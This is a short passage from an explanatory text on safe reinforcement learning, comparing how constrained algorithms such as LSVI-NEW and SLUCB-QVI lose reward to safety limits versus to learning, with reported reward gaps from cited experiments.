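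Avoiding unsafe states can exclude even more reward. If an effective drug makes one patient in a million tolerant and tolerance is a dead end, neither LSVI-NEW nor the policy it is compared against may use the drug. Its regret therefore doesn't include the lost reward.

Experiments can separate the reward lost while learning what is safe from the reward that the limit excludes, if they include the right comparison. In the synthetic experiment by Amani and colleagues, SLUCB-QVI and the version of LSVI-UCB that knew the cost coefficients respected the same limit, so the difference in their rewards mainly measures the loss from learning. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, LSVI-NEW earned 14% less reward than an algorithm without a limit in the synthetic environment and 10% less in the robot environment. These figures combine both losses, and the results do not show how much is due to each.
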